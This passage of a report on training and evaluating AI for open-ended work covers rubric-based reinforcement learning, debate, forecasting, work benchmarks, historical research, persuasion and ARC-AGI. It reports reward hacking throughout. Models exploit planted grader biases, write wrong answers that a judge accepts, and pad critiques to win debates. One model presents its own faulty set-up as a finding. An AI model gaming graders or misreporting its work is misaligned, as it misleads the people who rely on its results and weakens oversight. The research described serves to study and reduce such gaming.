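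A lenient grader accepts the vague remark about waiver and ranks the worse memo first, while a strict grader rejects it and ranks the memos correctly. But if Memo B also included the sentence "The owner's email may have waived the deadline" and kept the same conclusion, it would contradict itself and still get full marks from the strict grader, because no criterion covers whether the conclusion follows from the facts.

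Someone could add that criterion, but a grader would have to understand the law of waiver to apply it. The criteria that are easy to mark are the ones about whether something is present.

### Do better graders delay the problem?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found both failures in practice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit and measured the share of that credit that the whole panel rejected.

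With the weak grader on medical questions, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65%. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. This is good evidence that a better grader postpones over-optimisation. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds, such as crediting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic.

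The strong grader didn't fix the rubric's flaws. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but when the same judges compared answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91, the same kind of change as in Memo B. Mahmoud and colleagues think this probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while under 9% depended on being right or leaving something out. The judges were also models and may undervalue thorough answers, but the direction of the result is hard to dismiss.

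Other experiments show how readily models learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader, such as a bonus for certain words or for answers that praised themselves. In six of eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus, after 68 to 478 training steps. Training with an ordinary grader raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score ended at 36.1, below where it started.

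Tuning a grader to agree with people is not a reliable fix either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. An optimiser working against a grader in the same system also learned to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of terms the grader rewarded.

Several groups have therefore tried to make the target harder to game. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step. This modestly raised the scores given by a stronger judge, by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another.

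The most encouraging result is in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model, and it compared stories in pairs, which is easier than scoring each one. Training began with one criterion, and every 100 steps a new one was added and given half of the total weight, so the model had little time to exploit a fixed target. Training with a fixed rubric levelled off at a 55–65% win rate against the original model, while the new method reached about 75% by step 1,300 and was still improving after most such runs have stalled. GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons, but human readers also preferred the trained model's stories, 70.5% of the time.

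### Is judging easier than producing?

That experiment relies on the fact that a model, like a person, can often recognise good work it couldn't reliably produce, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. Toner explains that the approach appeals to developers because they can ask a language model to evaluate almost anything, but that nothing guarantees the evaluation measures what matters.

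Motwani and colleagues make the claim measurable by comparing G, the average quality of a single answer from a model, with V(N), the average quality of the answer the same model picks from N of its own attempts. The gap exists if V(N) − G is above zero for some N. In fiction, the gap appeared at N = 2, grew with N, and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. This shows that a model can distinguish its better stories from its worse ones, but not that it could identify a story better than any it could write, which a grader has to do if training is to continue for long.

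Mathematics allows a cleaner test because the grader's verdicts can be checked against an answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) used a weak Gemini model to judge a stronger one. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. Training on its verdicts, without the answer key, raised the stronger model's accuracy from slightly below that level to 72.6%, so a model can learn to outperform its grader. But then the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose.

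Adding a critic helped. In debate training, one copy of the model solves the problem, another argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both. If the judge gives the solver a score of r, the critic gets 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer than without the critic, while training with the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training without the answer key. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

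The critic also learned to game the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every debate, even when the solution was right. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this, but a complicated legal argument may not fit into that. Kenton and colleagues also report a similar experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but the gaming got worse.

A critic helps a judge only if it can spot errors the judge misses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on five pairs of models, using code and logic puzzles, without training the models. In three pairs, debate made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said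 instead of checking it.

The same problem arises whenever a grader shares the model's errors. If the model's answer omits that an email can waive a deadline, a grader with the same gap in its knowledge won't catch the omission. More training then makes the model more confident in the shared mistake. Elasky and colleagues note that model graders also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing.

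How much easier it is to judge work than to produce it also depends on the kind of work. A grader can see what is wrong with a clumsy logo by looking at it. But the worst fault in a legal memo is often a missing point, and in a history book it may be a document that the author never read. To find such faults, the grader has to redo much of the work.

### Using a good answer as the key

Many subjects have no answer key but do have plenty of good answers written by experts, such as published judgments or exemplary essays. A developer can use these to train a model without a grader. The model writes out its reasoning, the developer measures how likely it then is to produce the expert's answer, and reasoning that makes that answer more likely is rewarded.

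*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning by replacing the model's answer with the reference answer and averaging the probability that the model gives to each piece of it. Averaging works better than multiplying the probabilities, because a small change in one low probability can change the product greatly. For example, if a three-piece answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and slightly different reasoning raises the first to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the average only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. The method then subtracts the score that the reference answer would have had without any reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, against 52.0% for General-Reasoner, which needs a separate verifier model.

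But those benchmarks have short answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested rewards of this kind on long answers, including written proofs. Plain probabilities taught the model almost nothing, because the chance of reproducing a long text exactly is close to zero. Using the logarithm of the probability avoided that problem, but it only matched ordinary training to imitate the answers, and the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. This is the clearest negative result among the substitutes for questions that need long answers. Such rewards work poorly there because a good answer, such as a legal memo, can differ from the expert's in nearly every sentence.

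### Waiting for the outcome

Some judgements, such as forecasts, can be checked only later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls forecasting a "gray zone of verifiability" for this reason. Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

On a single question, the worse forecast can get the better score. Someone who gives a one-in-six chance of rolling a six scores 0.69 when a six comes up, while someone who was certain of it gets a perfect 0. Over many rolls, the first forecaster averages 0.14 and the second 0.83. Training therefore needs many resolved questions. Developers get them from past events and hide from the model anything published after the forecast date.

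This works fairly well. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between the probabilities it gives events and how often they happen. The model then beat one seven times its size. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let their model search for evidence during training, on more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, it learned to search less, and it beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer among the strongest.

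Nobody has to grade these forecasts, so the model can't raise its score by flattering a grader. It can still learn bad reasoning, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that training on single outcomes can encourage reasoning that rationalises what happened. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses one remedy, which is to score the research process with a rubric as well as scoring the outcome. But this again requires a grader, which the model could learn to flatter.

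In 2025, Toner suggested another delayed signal. Once enough people use AI agents, each user could mark a finished task as a success or a failure, and the developer could train the next model on those marks. That would suit travel bookings, but the bakery's owner would probably mark Memo B a success and find out about the email only when the supplier's lawyer replied. Lawsuits and business strategies do have outcomes, but these outcomes are few and slow to arrive, and each case happens only once, so nobody learns what different advice would have led to.

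### A partial method

Companies already train models on open-ended work, but most of what they have published covers only parts of the process. The experiments from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Motwani and colleagues' work with Microsoft, study methods and don't describe how a leading product was made. Elasky and colleagues say that developers train for creative writing and similar work largely with expert labels and ratings by models, and cite the Chinese company Moonshot AI as an example. *Rubric Dropout*, from the data company Scale AI, calls rubric-based training "a standard way" to handle tasks without verifiable answers. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that combining verifiers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones has worked better than either alone. For a memo, a program could look up the cited cases, and the rubric could cover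 the argument.

These methods are a partial version of the method that sceptics say is missing. The claim that substitute scores fail under hard training is right about fixed rubrics and weak graders, but too strong as a general rule. Stronger graders, changing criteria and critics have all made the gains last longer, and further progress should come as models become better graders. The remaining problem is the part of quality that graders can't detect. A long training run with blind expert ratings would settle the matter, but nobody has published one for legal advice, history or business strategy. Motwani and colleagues came closest to such a run, but they used ordinary stories and a small model, and their human raters compared the trained model only with its starting point.

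## How well do models reason in law, history, business and other open-ended work?

Companies publish little about how they train models for open-ended work, but in 2026 several outside groups gave the models real jobs and judged the results. Their findings seem to conflict, largely because they measure success in different ways.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on the work of its own staff. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, first tried to hand over parts of his job to AI agents, and they failed every task, as he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* By October Epoch had a set of 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and gave them to six models, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee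 would. Epoch graded their work by hand against a rubric of what it expects from staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) regard this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

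The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. When Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work in, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. A careful researcher would have checked the set-up after such a surprising result, but Astra presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too crowded to read.

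Epoch published a second round on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

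That last failing may be the most serious, because a model that can't recognize a better report has no basis for revising its own and would be a poor grader for training a successor. Kapoor's team also saw an AI system settle on a hypothesis too early and review its own work too leniently, so these weaknesses probably aren't limited to Epoch's tasks.

The headline finding still makes the models look worse than they are. Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that removes tasks once models can do them will tend to show models failing. The sample is also small, so a model with a 24% chance of passing each task would still fail all eleven about one time in twenty.

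A model can score 82% on average and still not pass a single task. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. An employer could get useful drafts from such a model but would still have to check them.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses far more tasks and takes them from the open market. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects, worth a combined $144,000, that came from 358 verified freelancers. The projects cover software, design, architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least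 as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the next scores, and Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports the latest.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
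| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

The rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. With 240 projects, chance could move the last figure by about six points in either direction, which is much smaller than the rise.

Models went from almost never matching a professional to doing so on two projects in five, even though no program can tell whether a client would accept an animation or an architect's drawing. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that open-ended work is out of reach for current methods. Outsiders can't rule out a sceptic's objection that Anthropic has found the missing method and kept it secret, but that would mean the method already exists.

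The rise is weaker evidence about reasoning than about work in general. The Center for AI Safety ran the newer models in better harnesses, so some of the earlier gains came from the surrounding software. The scoring also makes the change look more sudden than it was, because a project counts only if all of it is good enough. If each project had ten parts that all had to succeed, raising the success rate on each part from 69% to 91.5% would lift the automation rate from about 2.5% to about 41%. Models may have been improving steadily for some time before the index showed it.

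Some early failures had little to do with judgement. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' summary noted that 35.7% of failures in the original results involved incomplete or malformed files. Agents could fix many of those by handling software more reliably. Another 45.6% involved work below a professional standard, which is harder to fix.

The index also includes little work like the bakery's Memo B, where a misjudgement is harder for evaluators to spot than most faults in a logo or a game. A model could therefore score very well on the index and still give bad legal advice. In Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, reviewers gave the index a verdict of "Not enough info", more because of a lack of published detail than because of any known flaw.

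### Tests across many professions

OpenAI's test of professional work, GDPval, came out in September 2025, a few weeks before the Remote Labor Index. Its tasks came from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. That put it close to level with experts, whereas the best AI on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

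Most of that difference comes from the format. GDPval gives the model a full brief and asks for a single piece of work, such as a document or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects are longer and need more software, and Epoch's staff also have to work out what matters. Sorting out the facts before asking a model for a memo is likewise part of a lawyer's job.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has produced a newer test, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few of them. They worked with 14 specialist data companies on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, quantitative trading, chip design and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering.

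SemiAnalysis chose fields that suit investors who want to know where the best models will earn money. The selection is less useful for judging reasoning in every subject, because SemiAnalysis deliberately left out industries such as government, and most of the fields it kept are technical. Astra's first place also shows only how it compares with other models, not whether its advice is as good as a competent lawyer's.

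Astra leads on GDPx, but Fable 5.2 beats it by 17 points on Epoch's test. If open-ended ability were a single skill, good tests of it should rank the two models the same way. Either one of these tests measures something else, or "open-ended work" covers many skills that models acquire separately. Ma and colleagues' exam results suggest the second explanation, since training raised law scores much less than history scores.

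Models are further along in routine office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Much of this work can be checked even though the wider job is open-ended, because a customer record, for example, either contains the right entry or doesn't. ORGWorld tests more of the job by simulating whole nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Results vary so much between models that a claim about what "AI" can do in an office means little unless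 it names the model.

Strategy is harder to test than any of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what still separates current systems from ones that could automate most cognitive labour. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, AISI's paper based on those interviews, lists hard-to-verify tasks first and gives strategic decisions as an example, because their effects are slow to appear and hard to trace. Most of the interviewees think that scaling up language models could be enough for AGI, so this worry isn't confined to sceptics.

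One way to test a model's business reasoning is to give it a real business and measure the profit. Anthropic put an earlier Claude model in charge of a vending machine, and the business made no profit. This was a fair test of running a small shop, though it is old by the standards of late 2026. But profit also depends on luck and customers, and the test covered only one shop. Forecasts are easier to score, and training improved even small models' forecasting. But a company deciding whether to enter a market needs more than a good forecast of a rival's prices.

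Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, was more favourable after using Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable is "almost" there. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but he finds the gaps harder to describe than before, because simple errors and invented facts no longer explain them. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Epoch's findings, where the typical fault was a poor decision in the middle of otherwise competent work.

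### The anonymous sketchbook

The best-known result in history comes from Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada. Yale's Beinecke Library owns an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 round trip from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours, and only three dates. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, writes that he had spent many hours over several years trying to identify the artist. He gave GPT-6.2 Astra the problem before the model's release, expecting the task to be impossible.

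Astra took 22 minutes to name Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French viscount who had served in the British army. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, records on 6 June 1808 that Chabot was leaving for the interior with two companions. The date fits the sketchbook's route.
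2. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis mentions that Chabot kept a diary of the journey. Astra found the footnote and predicted that the diary would confirm the identification.
3. Humphries ordered copies from the archives. The handwriting, the dates and the places matched.
4. On 18 June, Chabot wrote that he had reached Fort St. Joseph and "made a sketch", and he described the view that appears in the sketchbook.

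This is real historical reasoning, because Astra formed a hypothesis from thin evidence and identified what would confirm it, and the confirming document turned up. Humphries repeated the experiment with Fable 5.2, which took about 35 minutes to reach the same name, Chabot, but missed the diary. The agreement between the two models makes a lucky guess less likely. The diary, about 162 handwritten pages on life in Canada and the fur trade, is also a find in itself.

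One success shows that Astra can solve a mystery like this, but we don't know how often it does, because nobody has counted the ones it failed to solve or answered wrongly. A library could measure a model's success rate by giving it a hundred anonymous manuscripts whose makers the library has identified but not yet announced.

It is also unclear how Astra's work compares with human ability. In his own account, Humphries says a person is unlikely to be able to replicate what Astra did. 凤凰网's *破解200年谜团！历史学家：AI存在局限性，对它很矛盾* (2026) reports that he later told Business Insider a person could have done it, but would have had to check hundreds of names and probably wouldn't have thought it worth years of work. By that later account, Astra's advantage was more in speed and sustained checking than in insight. That is still valuable, because most archives raise more questions than historians have time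 to investigate.

The question "Who drew this?" also has a definite answer, which a document can settle. Benjamin Breen, also a historian, had suggested two months earlier in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that models do best on such problems. He says it helps if experts have already identified the problem, the data are digitised and, most importantly, someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Ciphers fit this description even better, because a correct key turns nonsense into readable text and so needs little further checking. Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to crack a coded Napoleonic message from 1809 in six hours, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

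Some historians objected that the sketchbook was not representative of their work. Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, answers that Astra carried out, from beginning to end, a kind of research normally associated with professional historians, and that if the process is typical, the result is evidence about the future of the field. He is right about the process, because historians do spend a lot of time chasing references, and a model that can do this will change their work. But historians also have to explain events such as the start of a war, where they must decide how much weight to give each cause and no single document can confirm the answer as the diary in Cleveland did for the sketchbook. The sketchbook offers little evidence either way about whether models can make such judgments.

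Humphries himself noticed a possible drawback of training on mathematics. Astra sometimes gives him riddle-like answers that look wrong but turn out to be technically correct, especially when the evidence is incomplete. He suspects that its training favoured tasks like proofs, where an incomplete answer is a warning sign, whereas in history incomplete answers are often normal. This is only a guess, but it would be a plausible form of the narrow transfer that sceptics worry about, in which a model's reasoning carries over to a new field without the skill of expressing doubt appropriately.

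### Persuading and judging

AI has already passed human experts in one open-ended skill, persuading people by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the main one, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

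The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

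The advantage came mostly from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied exactly with the coached debaters. That is still impressive, because they were some of the best debaters in the world.

But persuading well is different from judging well. The researchers assigned the position, so the AI earned its score by moving people towards it, whether or not the policy was good. Judging well requires knowing which considerations ought to move a listener, not just which ones will, and being willing to conclude that the assigned side is wrong. A model could skilfully persuade the bakery's owner to cancel the contract even if she would then lose in court.

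Persuasion is also easier to measure than most open-ended skills. People mark their opinion on a slider before and after a conversation, and nobody has to decide who was right. A developer could train a model directly on the shift in opinion. Success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence about how well models reason in law or strategy, where no such quick measure exists.

The result casts doubt on every test that relies on human graders, because a model that can shift a stranger's view of a policy may also shift a grader's view of a memo. The AI in these experiments persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric training made answers more complete but less correct. A hurried grader may also reward answers that contain more information but are less correct.

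### Is the gap with mathematics growing?

Kapoor and colleagues' "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks implies that the former are improving faster. The two kinds of progress don't share a scale, so any comparison is rough, but the results from about the same months look like this:

| Work | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | August 2026: partial progress on a related problem | November 2026: proved |
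| Exponent for multiplying matrices (lower is faster) | About 2.37 | October 2026: at most 2.25 |
| Freelance projects, best agent | October 2025: 2.5% | November 2026: 41.3% |
| Epoch's tasks, Anthropic's Fable | October 2026: 65% | November 2026: 82% |
| Epoch's tasks, OpenAI's Astra | October 2026: 65% | November 2026: 65% |

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the matrix result, which concerns one of the basic operations in computing. Other mathematicians have since written up and extended the argument.

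In the last two rows, Fable gained 17 points, while Astra, if Epoch's two rounds are comparable, made no progress between versions over the same weeks, even though GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm that November. Fable's gain counts against the widening gap between checkable and open-ended work that Astra's result alone would suggest. Each company's priorities probably explain part of the difference between the models, as they seem to within checkable work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software, although programs can check both.

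The gap between AI's best work in mathematics and its best work in history has almost certainly widened, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far beyond what any mathematician had managed, while a patient historian could have done the work on the sketchbook. But the gap between AI and competent professionals in open-ended work has shrunk quickly, and that gap matters more for human-level reasoning in every subject. A model doesn't have to be as far ahead of lawyers as it is of mathematicians to count as a competent lawyer.

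The evidence that the gap between models and humans is shrinking is strongest where someone can inspect a finished product, as with freelance projects, and weakest for advice and interpretation. Models could therefore be improving slowly at judgement but faster at the visible parts of professional work, and existing tests would mostly measure the faster improvement.

### Why open-ended ability is hard to score

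That gap has the same cause as the training problem, because benchmarks and training both need a score that rises when the work improves. A cheap and reliable way to score legal advice would let researchers measure models and developers train them, but neither group has one. Published scores therefore lean towards work that is easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues note.

The lack of good scores also makes it hard for sceptics to prove their case. Anyone can show within hours that a model did badly at checkable work, but people may not find out for years whether its strategic advice was excellent or subtly bad. The absence of measured success in strategy is therefore weak evidence that models can't do it.

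Ho's remedy was to accept subjective grading. People judge how well models do tasks that they regularly do themselves, and repeat the exercise as models improve. This is slow and expensive, so Epoch has eleven tasks, while a mathematics benchmark can have thousands. Besides being realistic, the method makes a rising score less likely to come from over-optimisation, because a developer can't easily get a busy researcher to grade millions of training attempts.

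AISI suggests that another kind of evidence would be AI winning competitions that no program can grade, such as certain essay prizes, with the official judges deciding. A win would be hard to attribute to training on an answer key. But an essay prize rewards persuasive writing, which AI is already good at, and its judges may not check the sources. A better test for history would be to have specialists search the archive for documents that the essay ignored.

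## Can models solve kinds of problem they have never met?

A separate claimed obstacle to AGI is that models fail at problems unlike any in their training, whereas law, history and office work are well covered in a language model's pretraining text. François Chollet has made this argument since 2019, and both sides usually cite results from tests he designed.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because a developer can give it any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also work on other tasks. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers supplied the intelligence. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, allowing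 for its prior knowledge and practice. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he later compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

By this definition, a larger language model can know far more without being more intelligent. Chollet thought that pretrained models mostly retrieved and blended patterns from their training text. In 2024 he doubted that language models or scaling would solve his tests and said existing methods had plateaued, according to the forum post *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*. He also said OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

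### The grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's 2019 test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Pretrained models improved very slowly, and even the huge GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising and important step and said that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

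Chollet was right that larger pretrained models would not be enough, but he was too pessimistic about language models. They needed a way to adapt to a problem while working on it, and developers gave them one by training them to reason at length.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps or rules at once, so a puzzle took people about five minutes. Reasoning models first scored below 10%, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026. But the scores on both tests are hard to interpret. ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that developers can mass-produce similar puzzles for training. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

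### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, each a series of levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to be harder than the 25 public ones and to use different mechanics.

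An action is a move that affects the game, such as a key press or a click. Reasoning and tool calls don't count, so a model can reason for pages before each move without lowering its score. The action count therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, not how much it thinks.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize set a human standard by having 458 members of the public play the benchmark's games at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they solved, and could try each game only once. About ten people played each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

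That is all ARC Prize means when it says that humans score 100%. Individual players did much worse, completing every level of a public game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an AI completes the level in a actions, its score is

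S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. Until April, AIs were compared with the second-best human player, but ARC Prize found that one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard.

Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number. Suppose an AI matches people on the first level of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and one and a half times as many on level 3, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

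(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.44) / 15 = 19%

ARC Prize averages these scores over all the games. It stops a run once the AI has used five times as many actions on a level as humans did.

One critic quoted in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* argued that ARC Prize had designed the scoring method to produce low scores. Squaring lowers middling results, and without it the AI in the example would have scored 27%. But an AI that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still score 4%, so a score below 1% means that the AI finished very few levels.

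### One game and three kinds of failure

The public game cd82 involves a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner. A player has to work out roughly the following:

1. One key rotates the container.
2. Another key dips it in the paint.
3. The pattern in the corner is the goal.
4. The container's position determines where the paint ends up, so the player should turn it first and then dip.
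5. The same idea applies, with complications, on later levels.

Eight of 11 people completed all six levels, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero. It found the rotation by its fourth step and saw the dipping by its sixth, but never combined them into a plan. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identified this as the most common failure in 160 recorded games, in which the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it.

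The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand, and took a game about matching key combinations for Breakout. The models were forcing new problems into patterns from their training data, which is close to what Chollet had complained about.

In a third kind of failure, a model won a level without understanding how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

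### From below 1% to 100%

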